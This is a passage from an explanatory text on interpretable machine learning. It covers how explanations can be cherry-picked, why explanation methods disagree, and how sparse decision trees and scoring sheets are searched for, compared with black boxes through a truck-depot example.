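A supplier can also mislead people with true explanations. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan". Usually several such statements are true of the same case. If "ten years younger" would also have got the applicant the loan, a lender has an obvious reason to mention the debt instead. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this risk and notes that nobody can completely stop people using explanations to make a model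 look fairer than it is.

### Methods that disagree

Even when nobody is cheating, different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output. Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to one patient whom a neural network had classed as diabetic. SHAP counted body mass index against diabetes, but LIME and a third method counted it in favour. The fourth method ranked a measure of family history first.

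Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into such disagreement. The team also compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network with seven inputs from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Agreement was even worse on news text, though LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs. The researchers also asked practitioners how they settle such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, practitioners gave an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

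*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these explanation methods compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". A conflict is informative only when the methods share the same baseline and other settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, adds that changing the settings of a single method can also change the explanation, as the choice of baseline did for truck 42. A buyer could fix the method and its settings in advance to stop the supplier from choosing a convenient explanation, but this would not make the explanation match the network's computation.

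Readable models do not remove the problem entirely. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, kept the explanation method fixed and varied the model. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, pairs of models with identical predictions had clearly different SHAP rankings 35.4% of the time. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. Both explanations may be right, since the models compute their answers differently. By the same logic, a decision tree and a scoring sheet could agree on every truck and give different reasons. Choosing a readable model guarantees only that the stated reason is the one the depot used.

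This freedom of choice is open to abuse. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is close to the best. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) warn of "x-hacking", or picking a model from this set because its explanation is convenient. They tested AutoGluon and H2O, two tools that build many models automatically, on 28 datasets and found H2O's users considerably more exposed to x-hacking. A supplier of readable models could do the same by building fifty scoring sheets and offering the one that leaves out an embarrassing input.

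### Typing errors and bad records

Public bodies also have reason to want readable models because staff make mistakes when they enter data. Rudin says that Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. By her count, staff enter 137 factors by hand for each COMPAS survey. If we assume that each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%. For a model with three inputs, it is about 3%. Many typing errors would not change the result, but someone reading a three-line model can spot a wrong entry and immediately see how it affected the outcome.

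Users can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to do that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

COMPAS does not fit well into the case against complicated models. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin believes from its documentation that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. A published scoring sheet with 137 entries would have just as many typing errors. The Rodriguez case therefore supports using few inputs and disclosing the model, but it provides little evidence about neural networks.

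A readable rule can still rest on bad data. If mechanics at one base write down every defect while those at another write down half, a tree fitted to their records will underestimate the risk of the second base's trucks, and the error won't be visible in its four leaves. Slack and colleagues cite legal scholarship showing that bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because seemingly neutral inputs can be correlated with race or sex.

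A readable model can help people who know the subject find problems in its data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. She reports that interpretable models helped the team correct the dataset and uncover false assumptions about how the data was produced. A depot clerk who has never repaired a truck is less likely to notice such problems.

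### The right to contest a decision

People can challenge a decision more effectively if they can see how an official reached it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin court had violated his right to due process by considering a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing, because the developer kept the scoring method secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the information about himself and that the score was not the only basis for the sentence. But it required future reports containing such scores to carry written warnings, including one about the secrecy.

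Teachers in Houston had more success challenging a private company's secret formula, which their school district used to rate them by their pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. In 2017 a federal judge let their due-process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores, and the parties later settled.

Both cases were about secrecy, but if the formula had been a deep network, disclosing it would have given the defendant or the teachers a list of weights that no lawyer could use. To exercise a right to contest the reasoning, a person needs a model that is both open and readable, or at least an explanation they can check.

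Suppliers object that disclosure would destroy their trade secrets, and Rudin accepts that this is a real obstacle. She reports that three rules predict re-arrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could apply such rules themselves. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model, but concedes that too broad a requirement could reduce companies' participation in areas where machine learning might help.

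The Houston judge instead said that the company could keep its secrets, and that if secret scores violated due process, the remedy was for the district to stop using them in such decisions. This seems right for public bodies in general, because a supplier's reason for keeping its model secret does not justify an agency in using that model to fire people.

### Testing every path, and helping the enemy

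Testers can test every path through a small decision tree. This matters in war, where soldiers may meet combinations of inputs that never came up on the test range, because each combination will still lead to an output the testers have already seen.

An adversary who gets hold of the tree can run the same tests. If a sensor classes a vehicle as a tank only when its engine is hot and its hull is longer than six metres, the enemy knows to cool the engine or cover part of the hull. Rudin's general reply to worries about gaming is that a well-designed model uses inputs that people can improve only by improving what it measures. Someone who raises their credit score, for example, should have become more creditworthy. This argument works reasonably well for credit but badly for tanks, because cooling the engine changes the sensor reading without changing what the vehicle is.

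A readable model does not have to be public. An army can classify its decision tree and still let its own testers, operators and investigators read it. Complexity also offers little protection, since researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to an image can change a deep network's output. The objection still has force for equipment that the enemy may capture, because the enemy could understand a captured tree in minutes. It has much less force for truck inspections, because a driver who games the model by servicing his truck on time is doing what the army wants.

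### Responsibility after an accident

Suppose the depot releases truck 17 and its brakes fail. With the tree, an investigator can find that the depot released it because it had no oil warning. She can then ask whether the warning light was broken, and who decided to release all such trucks even though one in thirty had proved defective. With the network, she has no such rule to examine, so the supplier can blame the data and the depot can blame the supplier.

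Rudin sees a conflict of responsibility when companies profit from black boxes without having to answer for individual predictions. She compares these companies to the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality estimates from a company called BreezoMeter, which rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin writes that "we will never find out" how the model went so wrong. A readable model would make it easier to find the cause of such an error, but the company's liability would still depend on contracts and the law.

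The main objection to preferring a readable model is that proven performance may matter more. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to because it was effective. Hatherley and colleagues note that information about a black box's reliability can help a doctor justify accepting or overriding its output. Similarly, an inquiry might criticise a commander less for using an unreadable network that missed 1% of defects in a proper trial than for using a four-leaf tree that missed 20%.

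But a trial only shows how well a system works under similar conditions. The X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" could do well at the hospitals where it was tested and fail at one that labels its images differently. Armies face this problem more often than hospitals, since they cannot choose where they fight and their opponents try to surprise them. A reader who sees that a model depends on an oil warning can predict that it will fail on trucks with broken warning lights, even if the trial included no such trucks.

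But reading the model cannot replace the trial. One of the 30 test vehicles at leaf B was defective. With so few vehicles, the true defect rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%, and the depot can narrow that range only by taking more trucks apart.

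## How are accurate models with few decision points found?

The depot's four-leaf tree was an invented example. In practice, a computer looks for such a tree by trying candidates on training records, which are past cases with known outcomes, but it cannot try them all. Suppose the depot turns its records into 100 yes/no questions, such as "over 10,000 km?" and "over 15,000 km?". There are then 100 × 99 × 99, or about 980,000, possible trees with two questions on every path, and about 90 trillion with three.

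### Choosing one question at a time

The usual shortcut is a greedy method, which picks the best next question and never reconsiders it. The best known is CART (classification and regression trees), from 1984. CART tries each question on all the records, keeps the one that best separates defective trucks from sound ones, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. It measures how mixed a group is by the Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of defective trucks. The impurity is 0 when the trucks in a group are all defective or all sound, and 0.5 when half of them are defective.

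A greedy method can miss a small, perfectly accurate tree. Suppose a truck's brakes are defective whenever a mechanic has replaced exactly one of the two front pads. The table gives counts for 400 such trucks.

| Left pad | Right pad | Over 10,000 km | 10,000 km or less | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 45 | 55 | Sound |
| New | Old | 55 | 45 | Defective |
| Old | New | 55 | 45 | Defective |
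| Old | Old | 45 | 55 | Sound |

A tree that splits on the left pad and then the right pad classifies all 400 trucks correctly with four leaves, but CART does not find it. Half of the 200 trucks with a new left pad are defective, as are half of the 200 with an old one, so splitting on the left pad leaves the impurity at 0.5. Splitting on the right pad alone has the same result. Distance has very little to do with the fault, but splitting on it produces groups that are 55% and 45% defective, which lowers the impurity to 0.495. CART therefore splits on distance first.

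If the depot allows two questions per path, CART has only one left in each group, and neither pad question helps without the other. The finished tree misclassifies 180 of the 400 trucks, or 45%. With three questions per path, CART can classify every truck correctly, but it needs eight leaves instead of four. CART also prunes branches that contribute little, but it starts from the bottom of the tree, and the useless question is at the top.

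Greedy methods rarely fail so completely on real records. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which the best possible trees were more accurate than greedy ones by 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 10 points on some datasets.

### Putting a price on each leaf

The alternative is to judge whole trees instead of single questions. GOSDT (generalized and scalable optimal sparse decision trees), a method that Rudin and others published in 2020, gives each tree a score, and the lowest score wins:

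score = share of training records misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The user chooses λ (lambda), the penalty added to a tree's score for each leaf. Lower scores are better. At λ = 0.01, a tree with four leaves and 20% errors scores 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24, and a tree with eight leaves and 17% errors scores 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.25, so the smaller tree is better. At λ = 0.005, the scores are 0.22 and 0.21, so the larger tree is better. The two trees tie at λ = 0.0075. By setting λ, the depot decides how much accuracy it will give up for a smaller tree, and an auditor can ask it to justify its choice.

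The penalty for each leaf also makes the search manageable. Suppose the depot has 5,000 training records. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf adds 0.01 to the score, as much as 50 misclassified records. The leaf must therefore correct at least 50 records to offset its penalty. In a group of fewer than 100 trucks, a single leaf that gives the more common answer gets fewer than 50 wrong, so the search need not try any further questions there. Once the search has found a tree that scores 0.24, it can also ignore every tree with 24 or more leaves, because the leaves alone would add at least 0.24.

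Branch and bound applies this reasoning systematically. For each group of records, the search keeps two numbers: the lowest score of any subtree found so far (the upper bound) and a score that no subtree can beat (the lower bound). Measured in records, the tree's score of 0.24 is 1,200. Suppose that when the first question is "older than 12 years?", the lower bound is 700 for the older trucks and 550 for the younger ones. Any tree that starts with this question then scores at least 1,250, which is worse than 1,200, so the search rules out all of them. With three questions on every path, this step eliminates about 900 billion trees.

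The lower bounds are weak at first, often just the penalty for one or two leaves, and they rise as the search solves the smaller groups further down the tree. The search also stores its solution for each group. The trucks with both a long distance and an oil warning are the same trucks whichever question comes first, so the search solves that group only once.

### What the proof covers

A completed search proves that no tree within the size limit scores better than the one it found. This makes Rudin's proposed ban on unnecessary black boxes easier to enforce, because a buyer can run the search and see how accurate the best small tree is, instead of relying on the seller to look for one.

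The proof holds only for the training records, so the depot still has to test the tree on other trucks. It also depends on the list of questions, because GOSDT needs yes/no inputs and someone must choose the thresholds beforehand. One common technique, threshold guessing, takes them from a black box made of many trees. If the right threshold is 10,000 km but the list includes 8,000 km instead, the search will find the best tree that uses the wrong threshold. The score above treats a missed defect and a wasted inspection as equally bad, so a depot that considers a missed defect ten times worse must give defective trucks ten times the weight.

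Optimal search can also be very slow. The problem is NP-hard, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) note in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, so no known method stays fast on all large cases. The paper studies trees that look different but give the same output for every possible input. In the brake example, the tree can start with either the left pad or the right and still give the same outputs. Earlier software for detecting such pairs of trees could take exponentially long, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that a much faster check always works. An auditor can use it to test a contractor's claim that a redrawn tree gives the same outputs as the original.

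### Searching carefully only near the top

Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices do most of their damage near the top of a tree. Near the leaves, few questions remain and the greedy choice is usually close to the best one. Their method, SPLIT, therefore spends its effort at the top:

1. The user sets a lookahead depth, for example two questions out of a maximum of five.
2. The program uses branch and bound to search the combinations of questions down to that depth. It scores each combination by letting a greedy method fill in the rest of the tree.
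3. It keeps the best top, throws away the greedy parts below it, and replaces each of them with the optimal subtree for that group of records.

In theory, the time saved with five questions per path grows with the square of the number of yes/no inputs. In the team's tests on records of bike rentals in Washington DC, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds and SPLIT about 10. A variant called LicketySPLIT, which looks only one question ahead at each step, usually took about a second. Scores on records held back for testing were similar, and the team calls the loss in performance negligible. SPLIT could be slower than GOSDT when λ was so high that the best tree was tiny, but every method then finished in about a second.

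SPLIT does not prove that its tree is optimal, but it does guarantee that the tree scores at least as well on the training records as a greedy tree built under the same limits. Babbar and colleagues also prove that, for any limit on the number of questions per path, there are data on which SPLIT is almost always right while a greedy tree hardly does better than a coin toss.

The extra speed matters most when the depot wants several trees to choose from. RESPLIT, from the same team, collects an approximate Rashomon set of trees. For ten resampled versions of the bike records, it took just over three minutes, while an exact method took about four hours. On a dataset of spam emails, only 850 of the 1,422 trees it collected belonged to the set, though 93% either belonged or missed by no more than 0.01. A mechanic could pick from such a collection a tree that uses the oil warning on truck 42.

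*Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti, 2026) describes a newer approach, which uses a neural network to search for trees. The method writes many existing trees as strings of symbols and trains the network to convert the strings into points in a continuous space and back. A second model learns to predict from a point the accuracy and size of its tree. The program then moves step by step towards points with better predicted accuracy and size, converts them into trees and keeps the best one. The researchers report that these trees match the predictive performance of near-optimal methods and have a simpler structure. The network is a black box, but the depot would use only the finished tree, which an auditor can read and test in the usual way.

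### Finding whole-number points

A scoring sheet poses a different search problem, because its points must be small whole numbers. Fitting decimal weights and then rounding them can remove inputs from the score. Suppose a standard method gives an oil warning a weight of 1.6, and gives 0.4 each to long distance, old age and an earlier brake repair. Rounding produces 2, 0, 0 and 0, so three of the four inputs no longer affect the score.

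Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin's RiskSLIM searches the whole-number sheets directly instead of rounding. Its score has two parts, like GOSDT's. They are the logistic loss, which grows as the stated risks move away from what happened, and a penalty for each input that receives points. With ten inputs and points from −5 to 5, there are 11^10, or about 26 billion, possible sheets, before counting the choices of baseline risk. RiskSLIM places flat surfaces beneath the curved loss to get lower bounds, then uses branch and bound to discard whole ranges of sheets. If it finishes, it has proved that its sheet is optimal, but with many inputs it may not finish in a reasonable time.

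FasterRisk, which Rudin's group published in 2022, saves time by not proving that its model is optimal. It first fits decimal weights to a limited number of inputs, adding one input at a time and keeping several promising combinations. It then swaps individual inputs to find other models that are about equally good. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by various factors and rounds them to whole numbers, choosing up or down for each weight to increase the loss as little as possible.

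In the example, multiplying by 2.5 turns the weights into exactly 4, 1, 1 and 1. The total must then be divided by 2.5 before it is converted into a risk. If the baseline is −5 points, an old truck with an oil warning scores 4 + 1 − 5 = 0, which the logistic function converts into a risk of 50%. A truck with only the warning scores 4 − 5 = −1, which gives a risk of about 40%. FasterRisk produces a collection of sheets, so the depot can choose among them as it can with RESPLIT's trees.

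### Putting the riskiest cases first

In a falling rule list, the risk drops from each rule to the next. In the depot's list, for example, 60% of the trucks that match the first rule are defective, compared with 20% of those that match the second and 2.5% of the rest. An inspector who has time for only ten trucks can start at the top of the list and check the riskiest ones first.

*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to trees. Wherever one branch ends at a leaf and the other continues, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of every leaf on the other branch. The highest-risk cases therefore tend to reach an answer after few questions. The condition also speeds up the search, because the program can reject a question as soon as it creates a group with a higher risk than the last leaf on the path.

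The condition compares leaves only along the same path. The depot's four-leaf tree satisfies it automatically, because both answers to the first question lead to exactly one more question. To rank all the trucks, the inspector would still have to sort the tree's four leaves by risk herself.

The team's program, GRAVITree, penalizes each decision point at which both branches continue, instead of each leaf. A high penalty forces the result to be a rule list, while a low one allows it to branch. On data from a recidivism challenge by the US National Institute of Justice, the trees had an average error of 30.5% and missed 12.6% of positive cases. The lists had an error of 31.1% and missed 18.3%, though they needed slightly fewer questions to classify positive cases (2.5 instead of 2.8).

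The comparison with ordinary sparse trees is less clear. Falling trees needed fewer questions for positive cases on 16 of 22 datasets, often with a higher overall error. But on the recidivism, COMPAS and consumer credit data, which are among the closest to government decisions, they needed more questions and were about equally accurate. A buyer who wants the shortest explanations for high-risk cases should check that a falling tree provides them on the buyer's own records.

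Babbar and colleagues also tried to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using a sample with equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Their falling trees predicted the outcome correctly for 66% to 71% of the test patients. XGBoost, a popular black-box method that adds up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds, reached 73% on the same yes/no inputs and 78% on the original measurements. Most of the gap between the best falling tree and the best black box therefore came from turning blood pressure and other measurements into yes/no questions before the search began.

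### Short reasons from large models

The methods so far make the model itself small, but a very large model can also have short reasons for individual decisions. Someone refused a loan may care only whether the reason for that decision is short. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures how short a reason is with the sparse explanation value (SEV), which compares the case with a reference, such as a typical applicant, and counts how many inputs it takes to change the decision.

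In their example, a model rates an applicant as a high credit risk. She rents her home, has a high-school education and wants to borrow more than $10,000. The reference applicant has a mortgage and a bachelor's degree, wants $5,000 to $10,000, and is a low risk. There are two ways to count:

- SEV− starts from the real applicant and replaces her values with the reference's. No single replacement changes the decision, but replacing the loan amount together with either housing or education does, so SEV− is 2.
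- SEV+ starts from the reference and inserts the real applicant's values. The larger loan alone is enough to make the reference applicant a high risk, so SEV+ is 1.

The team reports that most trained models have an average SEV below about 3 on real datasets, even when the models are large. It also trains models to have an even lower SEV and reports that this does not reduce their accuracy.

SEV uses the black box itself, unlike the second model that printed "high mileage" beside the depot's trucks. Suppose the million-weight network sends a truck to inspection, and the depot finds that the network would have released the same truck without its oil warning. That finding is certainly true, because the depot ran the network on both versions, but it covers only that truck. The network might respond differently to another truck that also has a warning but has driven 200 km further. In the four-leaf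 tree, by contrast, the reason at leaf A applies to every truck that reaches it.

SEV depends on the choice of baseline, as SHAP's credit does, and like other counterfactual explanations, it lets a lender pick a convenient one. Sun and colleagues offer a version that leaves out inputs a person cannot change, such as age. This version is sensible for advising an applicant on what to do next, but it could mislead if given as the official reason for a refusal that a different age alone would have reversed.

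### Small trees that pass on the hard cases

If no small tree is accurate enough, a buyer can still use small trees for some cases and a black box for the rest. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) describes trees in which some leaves defer a case instead of predicting. Deferred cases go to a second small tree, which may defer some of them again, and so on. The black box decides the cases that the last tree defers. One example, which predicts high demand for rental bikes, uses two trees with 13 leaves in total before the black box.

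The program adds up penalties for each error, each decision point, and each case that reaches the black box. It lets a leaf defer to the black box when the penalty for a readable subtree would be too high. For example, suppose that 1,000 records reach a leaf, the penalty for deferring a record is 0.05 of an error, and the penalty for each decision point is 10 errors. Deferring all the records adds a penalty of 50 to the black box's own errors. A subtree that gave the same answers as the black box would add the same penalty if it had five decision points, so the program defers only if such a subtree would need at least five.

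The trees may defer to the black box where it has merely memorised its training records. It is very accurate on those records, so no small tree can match it, but it does badly on new cases. After each tree, the program therefore retrains the black box with full weight on the deferred records and less on the others, optionally decreasing with their distance from the deferred ones. This lets the black box specialise in the hard cases and still learn from similar ones.

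Heile and colleagues tested the method on 25 datasets, with XGBoost as the black box. The table shows accuracy on five of them when at most 25% of test cases could go to the black box.

| Task | One small tree, no deferral | Defer trees, at most 25% deferred | XGBoost for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit risk | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Income over $50,000 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
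| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Gamma rays in telescope images | 85.4% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| "Rl", a benchmark dataset | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

On the phishing data, the hybrid recovered almost all the accuracy that the single tree lost, while keeping at least three quarters of the decisions readable. On the credit data, the single tree lost hardly any accuracy, so a buyer could use it alone. The "Rl" dataset was much harder, and the hybrid closed only about half of the accuracy gap. When about 40% of cases could go to the black box, leaving about 60% of the decisions readable, the hybrid came within two percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets.

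"Readable" here means that a person can follow the path of a case. With half of the cases deferred, the hybrid came within two points of XGBoost using an average of at most 7.5 questions per case, and at most 5.5 on most datasets. A tree with short paths can still have many leaves, so an auditor who wants to read the entire readable part should ask for a limit on its total number of leaves as well as on the share of deferred cases.

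Overall accuracy can also hide where the errors are. In tests with a single defer tree, Heile and colleagues found that the black box's error rate on deferred cases could be more than ten times the tree's rate on the others. This is partly expected, because the tree defers the difficult cases. Suppose the depot's hybrid makes one error on the 75 trucks it decides with trees and five on the 25 it defers. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but its error rate on deferred trucks is 20%. The depot would learn this only if it counted the errors on the two groups separately.

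For a deferred truck, the auditor can read the path that led to the black box and see which kinds of trucks go there. If all of them are old trucks from the desert base, she can see that in the trees. She can also replace the black box without changing the trees' decisions. The depot could avoid a black box by passing the deferred trucks to an additive model or a mechanic, though 25 trucks in every hundred would be deferred, more than the 20 that the original tree sends to inspection.

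If the depot keeps the black box, the auditor cannot see why it released one deferred truck and stopped another. In a benefits office, the same arrangement would give most claimants a reason they could check, but leave those with the most complicated cases without one.

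## When can a small model match a large one?

In the tests of defer trees, a single small tree nearly matched XGBoost on some datasets and fell well behind on others. Researchers disagree about which result is typical. Many believe readable models are generally less accurate, but Rudin calls this a myth, at least for records with meaningful inputs. Her group has developed a theory of when a simple model can match a complicated one.

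### Breiman's dilemma and DARPA's graph

Leo Breiman, who co-invented the CART decision-tree method, called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma", after the principle that simpler is better. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. He also invented random forests, which build many trees, perhaps 100, with some randomness in each, and combine their predictions by vote. He graded these A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

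Breiman compared forests with single CART trees on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on all of them, though the gap varied greatly. On a diabetes dataset, the tree misclassified 25.3% of test cases and the forest 24.2%. On images of handwritten ZIP code digits, the figures were 17.1% and 6.2%. He advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

DARPA's 2016 call for research proposals presented the same idea as a graph of performance against explainability. In the graph, deep learning has the highest performance and the lowest explainability, and decision trees are at the opposite end. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call the graph "notional" and write that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between the two qualities.

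Rudin objects that the graph has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also doubts that comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 is a fair way to judge interpretable models. Gunning and Aha call the graph notional, effectively conceding that it is not evidence.

She also objects that such comparisons keep the dataset fixed. In her work on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, and correcting the records helped much more.

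Breiman did have data, but Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that he considered too few kinds of simple model. CART is greedy, choosing one split at a time without looking ahead, so its errors do not show how well the best small tree would have done. Breiman's other simple models were linear, so each input could only raise or lower the predicted risk at a steady rate. An additive model can also follow a curve, such as the risk of re-arrest, which falls with age and then levels off.

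Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, raised a similar objection in 2001, in a comment on Breiman's paper. On one dataset, his scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, while Rudin says it is the norm.

### Many models with about the same error

Hoadley also reported that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well. This is an example of the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named the effect, in the same paper as the Occam dilemma, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same crime. He once trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

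Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that one reason a small model can match a large one is noise, meaning chance in the outcomes. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows when making the prediction.

Noise makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose one model at the depot misjudges 5% of trucks and a cruder one misjudges 10%, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, whatever the truck's records look like. The better model is now wrong for 23% of trucks: 80% of the 5% it originally got wrong, plus 20% of the 95% it got right. The cruder model is wrong for 26%. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, and it is also harder to measure. In a test of 400 trucks, the typical sampling error in the better model's error rate grows from about 1.1 points to 2.1.

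Semenova and colleagues describe four steps from noise to simpler models:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of records to another.
2. A model's performance on its training records therefore becomes a worse guide to its performance on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this when they test models on records they held back, and they switch to simpler models. In an experiment on four datasets, the best number of questions per path for CART fell as the team added noise.
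4. Among simpler models, a larger share are about as good as the best one. The team found this pattern on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain conditions.

The team also randomly reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of nearly optimal small trees rose on average. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and a larger Rashomon set rests mostly on experiments, because they lack tight mathematical bounds.

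The second step also depends on how many records the analyst has. In the paper's formula, the main term grows with the variance of the errors divided by the number of records. In the depot example, noise multiplies that variance by about 3.7, so the depot could roughly offset the noise by collecting 3.7 times as many records. An agency with millions of case files may therefore benefit from a complicated model even when outcomes are noisy.

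### From many good models to a simple one

A large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models. Suppose the depot's model is a single distance limit, and the depot inspects every truck that has driven further than that since its last service. The limit can be any number of kilometres, but multiples of 1,000 are simpler. If every limit from 8,200 to 12,300 km is about equally good, the depot can choose 9,000, 10,000, 11,000 or 12,000. If only limits from 10,300 to 10,700 km are good, none of them is a multiple of 1,000.

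Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove a general version of this. They measure the distance between two models by how much their outputs differ. Suppose every good complicated model has a simple model within a distance δ (delta), which is 500 km in the example. They pack as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible into the set of good models. Each ball must contain a simple model, so there are at least as many good simple models as balls. The depot's range is 4,100 km wide and each ball is 1,000 km wide, so four balls fit.

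The theorem has three conditions:

- The Rashomon set of complicated models is large enough to hold such balls.
- The simple models approximate the complicated ones well, so that there is one near every good complicated model.
- A small change in a model causes only a small change in its error score.

Semenova and colleagues write that most of their conditions are not simple to verify in practice. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a simple and accurate model exists for the depot's records. It also doesn't show how to find one, so the depot would still need a search method such as GOSDT or FasterRisk.

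"Simple" is also a relative term. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, defend the second condition partly by pointing out that a single deeper tree can reproduce a whole collection of boosted trees, such as XGBoost's. But that tree might have thousands of leaves, which would make it no help to an auditor. The group reports that in experiments on tabular data, trees with about five questions per path often perform as well as boosted trees, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

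As a rule of thumb for deciding whether searching for a small model is worthwhile, Rudin and colleagues suggest running several very different algorithms. If they perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large. On loan records from FICO, seven methods, ranging from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, scored between about 70% and 74%. A tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. A buyer can run the same comparison before writing a specification, which also gives her a baseline accuracy for the readable model to match.

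### Equal accuracy, different decisions

A small model can match a large one's accuracy and still decide many cases differently. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof of the maximum disagreement. If the best model is wrong in 25% of cases, an equally accurate model can disagree with it in up to 50%, because each can be wrong where the other is right. A benefits office that replaces its black box with an equally accurate scoring sheet could therefore change the outcome for many claimants without reducing the number of errors.

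This freedom lets an agency look for an equally accurate model that treats protected groups more fairly. But Langlade and colleagues found that sparsity restricts the choice among scoring sheets and among decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin. Among models within one percentage point of the best training accuracy, some strongly favoured a protected group and others strongly disfavoured it. Strict size limits narrowed this range and sometimes did more harm to particular groups. An agency should therefore compare fairness as well as accuracy before deciding that a small model is good enough.

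### A simple rule that needs a large tree

A small decision tree can fail to approximate even a very simple rule. Suppose a mechanic checks a truck for nine signs of wear, and the truck needs repair exactly when most of them are present. A scoring sheet can implement this rule by giving one point for each sign and calling for repair at five points or more, but a decision tree needs 252 leaves to get every case right.

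A path through the tree can end at "repair" only if its checks show that at least five signs are present. If a truck has exactly five signs, its path must check all five, so a truck with a different set of five needs a different leaf. There are 126 ways to choose five signs out of nine, so the tree needs at least 126 "repair" leaves. By the same argument, it needs at least 126 "no repair" leaves, because each of those paths must show that five signs are absent.

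| Yes/no inputs | Leaves in the smallest exact tree | Points to add on a scoring sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 9 | 252 | 9 |

A smaller tree can only approximate the rule. Suppose each sign is present in half of all trucks, independently of the others. A six-leaf tree that checks three of the nine signs and follows their majority classifies about 71% of trucks correctly. A 20-leaf tree that checks five signs in the same way classifies about 79% correctly.

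Noise narrows this gap but doesn't close it. If noise randomly reverses 30% of the outcomes, the scoring sheet is right 70% of the time and the six-leaf tree about 59%. The Rashomon argument doesn't help the six-leaf tree, because no tree of that size comes close to the right rule.

Trees do better in other cases. In the earlier brake example, where exactly one new front pad meant a defect, a four-leaf tree was always right. A scoring sheet with one entry per pad cannot always be right, because if a new left pad adds enough points to trigger an inspection, and so does a new right pad, a truck with two new pads scores even higher, although it is sound. An additive model has the same problem unless it includes a term for the pair.

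The accuracy a buyer gives up therefore depends on the model's form as well as its size. A specification that requires "a decision tree with at most 16 leaves" would exclude the nine-line scoring sheet, which is more accurate and easier to read. Buyers would do better to let bidders offer any readable form, with a size limit for each. The choice of form often matters less on real records than in these examples. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues found that an additive model with no pairwise terms was about as accurate as a decision tree.

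### Noisy outcomes and near-certain ones

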